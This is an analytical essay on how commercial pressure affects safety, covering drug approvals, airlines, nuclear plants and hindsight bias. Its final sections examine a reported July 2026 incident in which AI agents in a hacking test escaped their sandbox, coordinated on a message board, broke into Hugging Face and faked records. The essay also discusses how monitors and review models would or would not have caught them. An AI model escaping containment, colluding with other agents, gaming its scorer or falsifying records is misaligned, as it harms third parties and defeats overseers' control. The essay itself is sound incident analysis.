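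Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Cohen and colleagues tested several innocent explanations:

| Possible explanation | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators leave the hardest drugs until December | Whether December drugs were chemically new or worked in a new way | No difference from other months |
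| Companies time risky applications for a busy month | Whether drugs that were due for a decision in December had more adverse effects | They didn't |
| More people take the December drugs | American data on how widely patients used each drug | The gap remained |

Drugs approved in December also had more adverse effects on average in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December, as one would expect if haste was the cause. The American estimate is less certain than the European one, and with the full set of controls it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

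Cohen and colleagues estimate that the rush to approve drugs in December leads to at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They assume 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse reports for a typical drug. A fifth more reports for each of these drugs would add about 18,500 reports, 7.6 percent of which would involve a death. The estimate is rough because a report that a patient died after taking a drug doesn't show that the drug caused the death. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so the rush might do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious.

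These studies matter for AI companies because FDA reviewers earn nothing from a drug's sales, so separating safety staff from the product team's bonuses, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model recommends, wouldn't protect those staff from deadline pressure. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone notices a missed deadline immediately, while a poor decision may take years to be discovered. Cohen and colleagues add that an approval visibly counts as output, but nobody can see the harm a rejection prevented.

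### Airlines with poor profits

Pressure can also come from a shortage of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after a bad year. In simplified form, her model is

expected accidents = D × exp(a – 0.969m)

where D is the number of departures in thousands, m is the airline's operating profit the year before as a fraction of its sales, and a stands for everything else, such as the length of its flights and the general improvement in safety over time. If the profit margin rises by 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in her data, the accident rate falls by about 7 percent, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. Accidents are so rare that this estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of about 1 percent.

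Good management could produce a link between profits and safety even if a shortage of money didn't make airlines less safe. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own average over the years, so that lasting differences in management between airlines couldn't affect the result. The estimated link became stronger and more precise. She also used the previous year's profits, because a crash can cause a loss in the year it happens.

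The effect seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, a small one that improved its margin by 7.6 points had about 19 percent fewer accidents, while large airlines showed no clear effect. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that the regulator may supervise them more closely. The accident data were too sparse to prove that size mattered. Reports of lesser incidents showed a much clearer difference between small and large airlines, but airlines have some choice about what they report.

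Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978, when the government stopped regulating airlines' business decisions. So more competition doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes, at least when a safety regulator stays in place.

A later study suggests that the relationship between profit and safety isn't linear. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, he found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident became 7 percent less likely.

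Rose's formula couldn't have revealed this pattern, because it allows accidents only to rise or only to fall as profit increases. Madsen's result also fits Caskey and Ozel's. In both studies, companies are less safe when they are close to a target, where a small saving could decide whether they reach it. An airline with no hope of reaching its target has less reason to skimp on maintenance, although it may have less money for it.

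### Nuclear plants under new owners

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that changed owners with changes at the others over the same years, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. The plants with new owners had fewer unplanned power changes caused by faults, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among employees. They also produced much more electricity. Earlier research had found a rise of 10 percentage points in output, and *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental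 Regulation* (Karney, 2019) confirmed it with more years of data.

Hausman attributes this to the cost of an idle reactor. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Suppose a reactor makes $600,000 a day when running, and $1 million of extra maintenance would cut the chance of a 30-day shutdown by 10 percentage points. The shutdown would cost the owner $18 million, so the maintenance is worth $1.8 million to the owner, who therefore pays for it. A utility that can recover its costs from customers has less to gain from the maintenance and may skip it.

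The same owner might refuse a different repair. Suppose it costs $500,000, prevents no ordinary shutdowns, and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 100,000. The repair is worth $1 million to society, but only $50,000 to an owner who would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion. (All these figures are invented.) Hausman couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and she warns that limited liability makes an owner's incentive to prevent one too weak. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and it may not hold for a plant that is about to close.

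The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller benefit, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in a published comment. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results weaken the evidence that safety improved but don't show that it declined.

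Emergency shutdowns are also a measure that favours profit-seeking owners, because those owners want to avoid them. The number of reported incidents can rise even if a plant is no more dangerous than before. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* found that closer monitoring at French plants made managers report more of the incidents they were supposed to report, but didn't significantly increase the care they took. The reactors' new owners may also have been better at running reactors for reasons unrelated to profit, such as experience with several plants.

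Still, Hausman's results are the best evidence against a simple rule that commercial pressure makes work dangerous, though they may not apply to other periods. ProPublica reports that veterans of the nuclear regulator now accuse the Trump administration of limiting the agency's oversight in dangerous ways. If the veterans are right, the results are a poor guide to what profit-seeking owners would do today.

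### When does pressure do harm?

Much of the difference between these cases seems to depend on whether the people in a hurry bear the loss, how soon a failure becomes apparent, and whether an outsider can stop the work.

| Case | Who bears the loss | How soon a failure shows | Who can stop the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that just meet forecasts | Mostly the injured workers | At once, but the cost to the firm comes later | Unions and regulators, in some workplaces | More injuries |
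| Drugs approved before a deadline | Patients | Often after years | The FDA, which is itself in a hurry | Probably more safety problems |
| Small airlines after a bad year | Passengers and the airline | A crash at once, poor maintenance later | A regulator | Probably more accidents |
| Large airlines after a bad year | The same | The same | A regulator, perhaps a stricter one | No clear effect |
| Nuclear plants with new owners | The owner, for faults that stop the plant | Usually at once | A regulator that can shut the plant | No worse, perhaps better |

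The evidence is strongest for the first condition, because Caskey and Ozel compared firms under similar pressure and found a smaller effect where injuries were more expensive. The other two conditions are inferences from a few industries that differ in many other ways. The drug studies also suggest that an outsider with the power to stop the work needs enough time to use it. The FDA could reject any drug, but it seems to have checked less carefully near a deadline.

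Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI companies, and one would be difficult. If 20 percent of unhurried launches had a serious fault, and hurry raised this by 12 percent, to 22.4 percent, researchers would need about 4,500 hurried and 4,500 unhurried launches to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If hurry doubled the risk to 40 percent, they would need about 80 of each, which is still a lot of major releases. For now, we have to ask how far AI companies meet the three conditions.

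Who bears the loss depends on the type of failure. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face intrusion was a little like a reactor sitting idle, because the company had already paid for the chips. It therefore has a commercial reason to prevent another intrusion. It would lose much less if its model slightly improved a stranger's chances of making a weapon. The main difference from the nuclear case is that OpenAI chose to pause, and a company with that choice can avoid the cost by continuing to train.

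Some failures also take longer to notice than others. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, whereas the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors lasted almost a year. Pressure is likely to do more damage to safety work that prevents slow or hidden failures, because a manager can neglect that work through several launches before anyone notices.

AI companies do worst on the third condition. OpenAI itself cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and third-party evaluators usually depend on the developer even for access to a model. Apple is the clearest example so far of an outsider with real leverage, because it could have kept the Chinese virtual try-on app out of its store. Evaluators with similar power over the largest models might still behave like the FDA in December if they had only five days to test each one.

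## Why do failures look foreseeable afterwards?

After a serious failure, investigators usually find that somebody had warned about it, and critics then call the failure foreseeable. They may mean that someone predicted it, that any reasonable person would have predicted it, or that the warning justified the time and money needed to act on it. Each claim needs different evidence.

In March 2009 Giampaolo Giuliani, an Italian laboratory technician who measured radon gas, predicted a damaging earthquake near the town of Sulmona, but none came. About a week later, an earthquake devastated the nearby city of L'Aquila. He had predicted an earthquake in roughly the right region, but seismologists had no good reason to believe him, and acting on his warning would have meant evacuating the wrong town. A precaution can be worth taking even when nobody expects the harm. People fit smoke alarms without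 predicting a fire, because an alarm is cheap and a fire could kill them.

These claims are harder to distinguish once we know what happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

### Knowing how the story ends

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff, a psychologist, gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event. One account described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were fighting in their own mountains against British commanders used to the plains.

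The students read four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group wasn't told which ending had happened. Four other groups were each told that a different ending was the true one, so three of them received false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

Students who didn't know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57 percent. Believing the Gurkhas had won raised students' estimate of the Gurkhas' chance from 21 to 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

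The supposed ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. An investigator who knows why a product failed may similarly notice a memo that looked unimportant among hundreds of others before the failure.

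Fischhoff then asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. People may also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. A witness who tells an inquiry "I always thought this would go wrong" may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

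Later studies suggest that the bias is real but usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) also found a small overall effect in 122 studies.

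Direct replications of Fischhoff's work disagree. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) had 890 participants repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, and found an effect of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of 0.12. We should therefore expect investigators to overestimate how predictable a failure was, but not assume that hindsight can make any accident look inevitable, since only about 2 percent of Fischhoff's students who received an ending thought it had been certain.

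### Judging a precaution after the flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes how people judge a precaution. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. No boats used the river in winter, so the city had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to stay and raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million.

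American courts often judge such decisions by a rule from Judge Learned Hand, under which someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. The city should therefore have hired the operator if the chance of a flood was more than 10 percent a year.

One group of students played a city committee deciding in advance whether to hire an operator. The other group played jurors after the city had chosen not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups heard almost identical evidence, including a memo in which the city's disaster commission recommended considering an operator. Only 24 percent of the committee members would have hired one, but 57 percent of the jurors held the city responsible for not doing so. In a recording, a judge asked some jurors to think about how events might have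 turned out differently, but this made almost no difference.

We can't tell from these results alone which group was biased. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case the committee was too relaxed. But the evidence in the case seems to support the committee. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or 8 percent, and something would also have had to block the bridge. If a flood required both, its chance was below the 10 percent threshold.

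Kneer and Skoczeń later found a similar effect with another flood in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. They told people about a farmer who spent her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. People who read that a flood then killed a worker and his two children thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than people who read that the river stayed low.

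### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias can affect people even when they know the exact odds. For *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from –3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and –0.05 if he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

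Twenty students is a small sample, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The doctor's average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Even the 44 people who said the result shouldn't count rated successful decisions higher.

Baron and Hershey also found that people judge a cautious choice by how the risky one would have turned out. In one question, a man took $200 instead of an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from –30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won it. Colleagues may therefore think worse of a manager who delays a launch and finds nothing wrong.

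Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Suppose half of all launches are careless, and 4 percent of careless launches fail, compared with 1 percent of careful ones. If we know only that a launch failed, there is an 80 percent chance that it was careless. But once we know everything the managers knew, we learn nothing more about the quality of their decision from the failure.

### What a warning is worth

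Suppose that 2 percent of launches end badly. Somebody gave a warning before 90 percent of those, but also before 30 percent of the launches that went well. (All these figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 launches, 20 fail, 18 of them after a warning. Of the 980 that go well, 294 also had a warning. So there were 312 warnings, and the chance of failure after a warning was

18 / (18 + 294) = 5.8%

An inquiry into a failed launch will find a warning nine times out of ten and may conclude that managers should have known. But a manager who received such a warning beforehand would have been right to think that the launch would probably go well, since only about 6 percent of launches with a warning fail. The warning was still useful, because the failure rate is 2 percent overall and 0.3 percent without a warning.

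A 6 percent chance of failure can justify a delay. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost $40 million, while an incident cost the company $500 million and society $5 billion. Suppose a week of investigation would prevent half of the failures that follow a warning, cutting the chance of failure by 2.9 percentage points. The delay would then be worth about $14 million to the company and $144 million to society. The company would lose money by waiting, but the delay would still benefit society, even though the launch would probably have gone well without it.

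The answer also depends on how often people warn about launches that turn out well:

| Successful launches with a warning | Warnings in 1,000 launches | Chance of failure after a warning | Cost of delays for each failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 2% | $4.0 billion |
| 30% | 312 | 6% | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | 116 | 16% | $520 million |
| 3% | 47 | 38% | $210 million |

In every row, 90 percent of the failed launches had a warning, so an investigator who studied only failures couldn't tell the rows apart. A warning doesn't help the manager predict failure in the top row, because people warn about nearly every launch. In the bottom row, even a company that cared only about its own losses would delay the launch after a warning.

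A cheaper response can also make weak warnings worth acting on. If a quick check costing $5 million stopped as many failures as the week's delay, the company in the 30 percent row would spend about $170 million for each failure it prevented, much less than the $500 million each failure would cost. Managers would then have an option between ignoring a warning and postponing the launch for a week.

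### Scattered signals and incomplete records

Sometimes an organisation has enough information to predict a disaster, but no single person does. The sociologist Barry Turner described this in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official inquiries into accidents in Britain. He argued that a disaster usually follows an "incubation period", in which events that conflict with people's beliefs about the danger build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. During this period, information is scattered across departments, outsiders complain and get no proper answer, and a familiar problem distracts people from a worse one.

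One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a tip of colliery waste slid down a mountainside in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, the local council's engineer had written to the National Coal Board, which ran the colliery, about the danger of tipping slurry behind the village school. Local complaints focused on the wet waste, which distracted attention from the stability of the whole tip. The Board also left tips to mechanical engineers, who knew little about how ground moves.

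Something similar could happen at an AI company. A support worker might know that customers have found a trick to get round a filter, a red teamer might know why the trick works, and an engineer might know that the monitor skips that kind of request. Each sees only a minor fault. After someone exploits all three faults together, an investigator can list them on one page, and the danger looks obvious.

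Under Turner's theory, "nobody knew" can be a poor defence for an organisation even when no employee saw the danger, because the organisation could have combined what each of them knew. But Turner's evidence, like that of the accident inquiries described earlier, comes only from disasters. Organisations that avoided disaster may have had similar scattered signs of trouble, so these signs don't show that an organisation was unusually careless.

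Fischhoff was partly inspired by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure beforehand, with conflicting meanings. According to Fischhoff's *Hindsight bias*, she showed how the bias led people to blame the navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

The records that investigators use are incomplete too. People search old emails for warnings after a failure, but not after a success. Someone who warned of a failure that happened has a reason to produce their copy, while someone whose warning didn't come true may prefer to forget it. Suppose every warning before a failed launch is found, but only a fifth of the warnings before successful launches are. In the example above, outsiders would see 18 warnings that came true and 59 that didn't, and would think that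 a warning meant a 23 percent chance of failure instead of 6 percent. Records can also mislead in the other direction, if guilty managers delete them or employees are afraid to write anything down.

Finally, an inquiry is under pressure to hold somebody responsible. Families want an explanation, and politicians want to show that they have acted. The organisation may prefer to blame one manager, because dismissing them costs less than redesigning its procedures. Kneer and Skoczeń found that people wanted more punishment when the result was harmful, and that only about a third of this effect came from changes in how likely the harm seemed or how negligent the conduct seemed. People apparently want punishment partly because of the bad result itself.

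*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) gives the L'Aquila earthquake case as an example of hindsight bias. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they hadn't warned the public. Two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists and cut the official's sentence. The case is a complicated example, though, because prosecutors argued that the group had wrongly reassured residents, which is easier to avoid than failing to predict an earthquake.

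### When hindsight bias becomes an excuse

Managers who ignored a good warning have a reason to say that the problem only looks clear in hindsight. Sometimes the records show that it was clear at the time. In 2005 the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a long memo arguing that Bernard Madoff was running a huge fraud. He noted, for instance, that there weren't enough options on the market for Madoff's supposed trading strategy. Madoff confessed in December 2008. The next year, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received several detailed complaints but had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

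Markopolos wrote his memo three years before Madoff's fraud collapsed, so hindsight bias can't explain away his warning. It could make us exaggerate how persuasive the memo was to an official who received many other tips. But the official needed only to make an easy check, which didn't require believing Markopolos. The engineers who argued against launching Challenger also made their case before the accident.

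The bias is also too small to excuse every bad decision. A shift of about 11 percentage points could change the verdict on a close decision, as in the Duluth case, but not on one where the danger was overwhelming. And 43 percent of Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors cleared the city of negligence even though they knew about the disaster.

Some of what looks like bias may also be learning. If a model gets around a safeguard that everyone trusted, engineers should conclude that similar safeguards are weaker than they thought. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier experiment in which people who learned the correct answers to some questions misremembered their earlier estimates but made better ones about new cases. The engineers would still be wrong to assume that they, or anyone else, should have held the new view before the failure.

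### Five questions about a warning

We can judge more fairly by asking five questions about a warning. Did someone write it down before the event? Was it specific? Did it reach a person who could act? Could that person have told it apart from warnings that came to nothing? Would heeding it have taken little effort compared with the loss it might have prevented?

| Question | Aberfan | Madoff | L'Aquila |
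|---|---|---|---|
| Written down beforehand? | Yes, in letters from 1963 | Yes, in a memo from 2005 | Only for another town |
| Specific? | Partly: the right place, but mostly about slurry | Yes | No |
| Reached someone able to act? | Yes, the Coal Board | Yes, the SEC | Yes, local officials |
| Distinguishable from false alarms? | Probably, since the same tip had already slid in 1963 | Yes, because officials could check its claims | No, since the last prediction had just failed |
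| Cheap to heed? | Yes, for a survey of the tip | Yes, for a check on the trades | No, for an evacuation |

By this test, the Madoff fraud was foreseeable and the L'Aquila earthquake wasn't. Aberfan was probably foreseeable too, since an engineer who surveyed the tip because of the slurry might well have noticed that it was unstable.

A written record matters because people misremember what they predicted. The warning also has to be specific, since a vague one fits almost any failure. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's testers said that a model felt slightly off, which could have described dozens of faults besides the flattery that turned out to be the problem. A warning is specific enough if someone can tell from it what to check. No useful warning gives every detail, and a company that demanded every detail could excuse almost any failure.

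Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment with 84 German judges. Those who knew what harm had occurred rated that particular harm as more foreseeable than the other judges did, and were more likely to find negligence, but they didn't rate harm in general as more foreseeable. An investigator should therefore check whether documents written before the event mention the particular danger, instead of relying on a feeling that it was obvious.

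It is hardest to tell whether a warning stood out, because this requires evidence about launches that went well. An investigator could give outside experts the files on ten launches, only one of which failed, remove anything that reveals the result, and ask which launches they would have delayed. If they would have delayed eight of the ten, the warning before the failed launch wasn't distinctive. If they picked only the one that failed, managers would have to explain why they went ahead with it. The test only works if the experts haven't heard about the failure, so it would be difficult to run after a well-publicised one.

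Warning investigators about hindsight bias probably won't help much. Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that such warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people to reconstruct what others knew at the time might help. Kneer and Skoczeń reduced the bias most when an expert told people how likely the harm had been before it happened, but for a new kind of AI failure there may be no expert who knows.

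The five answers shouldn't just be added up. An expensive precaution can be justified if the possible loss is enormous, as in the example where society gained from a $40 million delay. If a warning never reached the person in charge, that may clear the person but not the company, which decides how warnings are passed on. The test applies only when somebody gave a warning. A company that never tested its model, or that punished people for putting their doubts in writing, might have no warnings on file, so an investigator would also have to ask what a reasonable company would have looked for.

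## Was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face foreseeable?

By early July 2026, OpenAI had good reason to expect that its models would break out of a test again, but much less reason to expect that hundreds of them would attack another company. A precaution against another breakout would probably have prevented the attack, so the case against OpenAI doesn't depend on anyone having predicted it.

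OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which a model has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. Each agent was meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems using login details that people had left exposed online and other flaws they found in those systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers use.

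Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents on the board sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part.

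The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers lost no data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

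OpenAI gave its own account on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), from which most of these dates come.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages during training and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service during a hacking test | On-call staff traced a security alert to the test and advised that it needn't stop |
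| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' access |
| 6–7 July | | Staff brought a rebuilt service online, reported a flaw to its maker and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
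| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after an alert |
| 20 July | | Staff linked the two intrusions and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on its own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, Hugging Face might have discovered OpenAI's role first, because the name of an OpenAI server had come up in Hugging Face's investigation.

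According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that agents had been using the service as a message board. But an internal team had seen agents doing this in late May, and OpenAI also writes that the staff who investigated the June alert linked it to the same activity. If those staff made the link at the time, at least two groups of employees knew something that the leaders needed to know in July. This closely resembles the scattered knowledge that Turner described.

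The missing knowledge mattered because the July team treated the problem mainly as a break-in to one service. They closed the routes they had found, and wiped the message board only as a side effect of the rebuild. Someone who also knew what had happened in May would have had more reason to doubt that the repair would hold, since agents had been getting around their restrictions for six weeks and passing on what they learned.

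OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. They may have been reassured once they traced the alert to a hacking test, where hacking is expected, even though they didn't know how serious the problem could become. NASA's managers also knew where the foam came from, and worried less about it once they could call it "in-family", without knowing how much damage it could do.

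### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

Besides the filters that block hacking, the test lacked other safeguards, some of which would have interfered less with the measurement. OpenAI's products come with standing instructions to stay within bounds, and its coding product offers a second model that reviews risky actions. The company also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests where the intrusion began.

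OpenAI tried these protections after the incident and reported the results in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The filters would have flagged the models' output, but this is weak evidence, since they would presumably also have flagged an agent that was hacking only its assigned target. The reviewing model's results are more relevant. In preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI checked.

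The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from the company's products. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven of 700 agents inclined to attack, and one that found a way in could tell the others. But the agents also encouraged each other, so with so few inclined to attack, the attack might never have started.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be too generous, because when OpenAI reviewed the incident it improved its monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the current monitor includes those improvements, it would be fairer to ask what the monitor of early July would have caught. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had received one two weeks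 before the breach.

The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI could have removed them, but it would have lost the hardest part of a test meant to find the limits of its models' ability. A better remedy might be to let an agent report that a task seems impossible, which OpenAI now says it is training its models to do.

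### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it began requiring reasoning to be monitored in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It later described wider coverage. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings.

The change most relevant to a future warning is that when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas at Thiokol it fell on the engineers who objected. The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June, though, because staff could have classed that alert as less severe.

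OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. These rules would have been useful on 7 July, when the tests resumed two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over the service.

### What employees said about pressure to ship

According to a New York Times report of 29 September, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives months before the intrusion to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests (also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that no further security measures followed (passage reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*).

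A Chinese summary of the same report, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that employees said president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most everyday security decisions. Outside security researchers complained that OpenAI had at first dismissed flaws they reported in its other systems. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of an AI security company, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than strengthening its infrastructure.

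OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster.

This is better evidence than most accounts from former staff, because journalists saw messages written before the intrusion. Hindsight can't have changed the emails' contents, though it may have affected which ones the employees chose to show. But the emails don't show that a deadline caused the intrusion. The public accounts don't establish that they concerned ExploitGym. The research model behind most of the attack also had no release date, although the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol alongside it and may have neglected monitoring for both.

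OpenAI's technical report establishes that the monitors weren't running on these tests, that staff failed to pass on early signs, and that training had rewarded some models for getting round obstacles. It doesn't give a deadline as a cause. OpenAI says the gap in monitoring arose because it had concentrated on coding agents rather than research. A deadline could also have contributed, since a company in a hurry has to choose what to monitor first. A company writing about its own failure also has little reason to volunteer that executives had put the schedule first.

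### What the outside investigators couldn't examine

An independent inquiry could have settled some of this, but Wijk and colleagues had a much narrower task. OpenAI set their review period as 26 June to 13 July, and they looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onwards. This short window left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also draws attention to the short window.

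The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and the test. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their task didn't include checking its claims. The staff column of the timeline, including the decision of 27 June, which fell within the agreed dates, is therefore based almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

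OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to analyse some 1,300 very long records of agents' work. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

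A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, argued that such terms meant nobody could call it independent. This seems too harsh about what the report covers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, returned twice to look at more data, and published embarrassing findings, including that about 7 percent of the agents whose records they studied had faked parts of those records. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke in mostly to learn how to fool the software that scored them, whereas many people had thought they were trying to steal answers. However, nobody asked the investigators to find out whether managers should have acted sooner, and on that question this omission matters more than the commenter's complaint.

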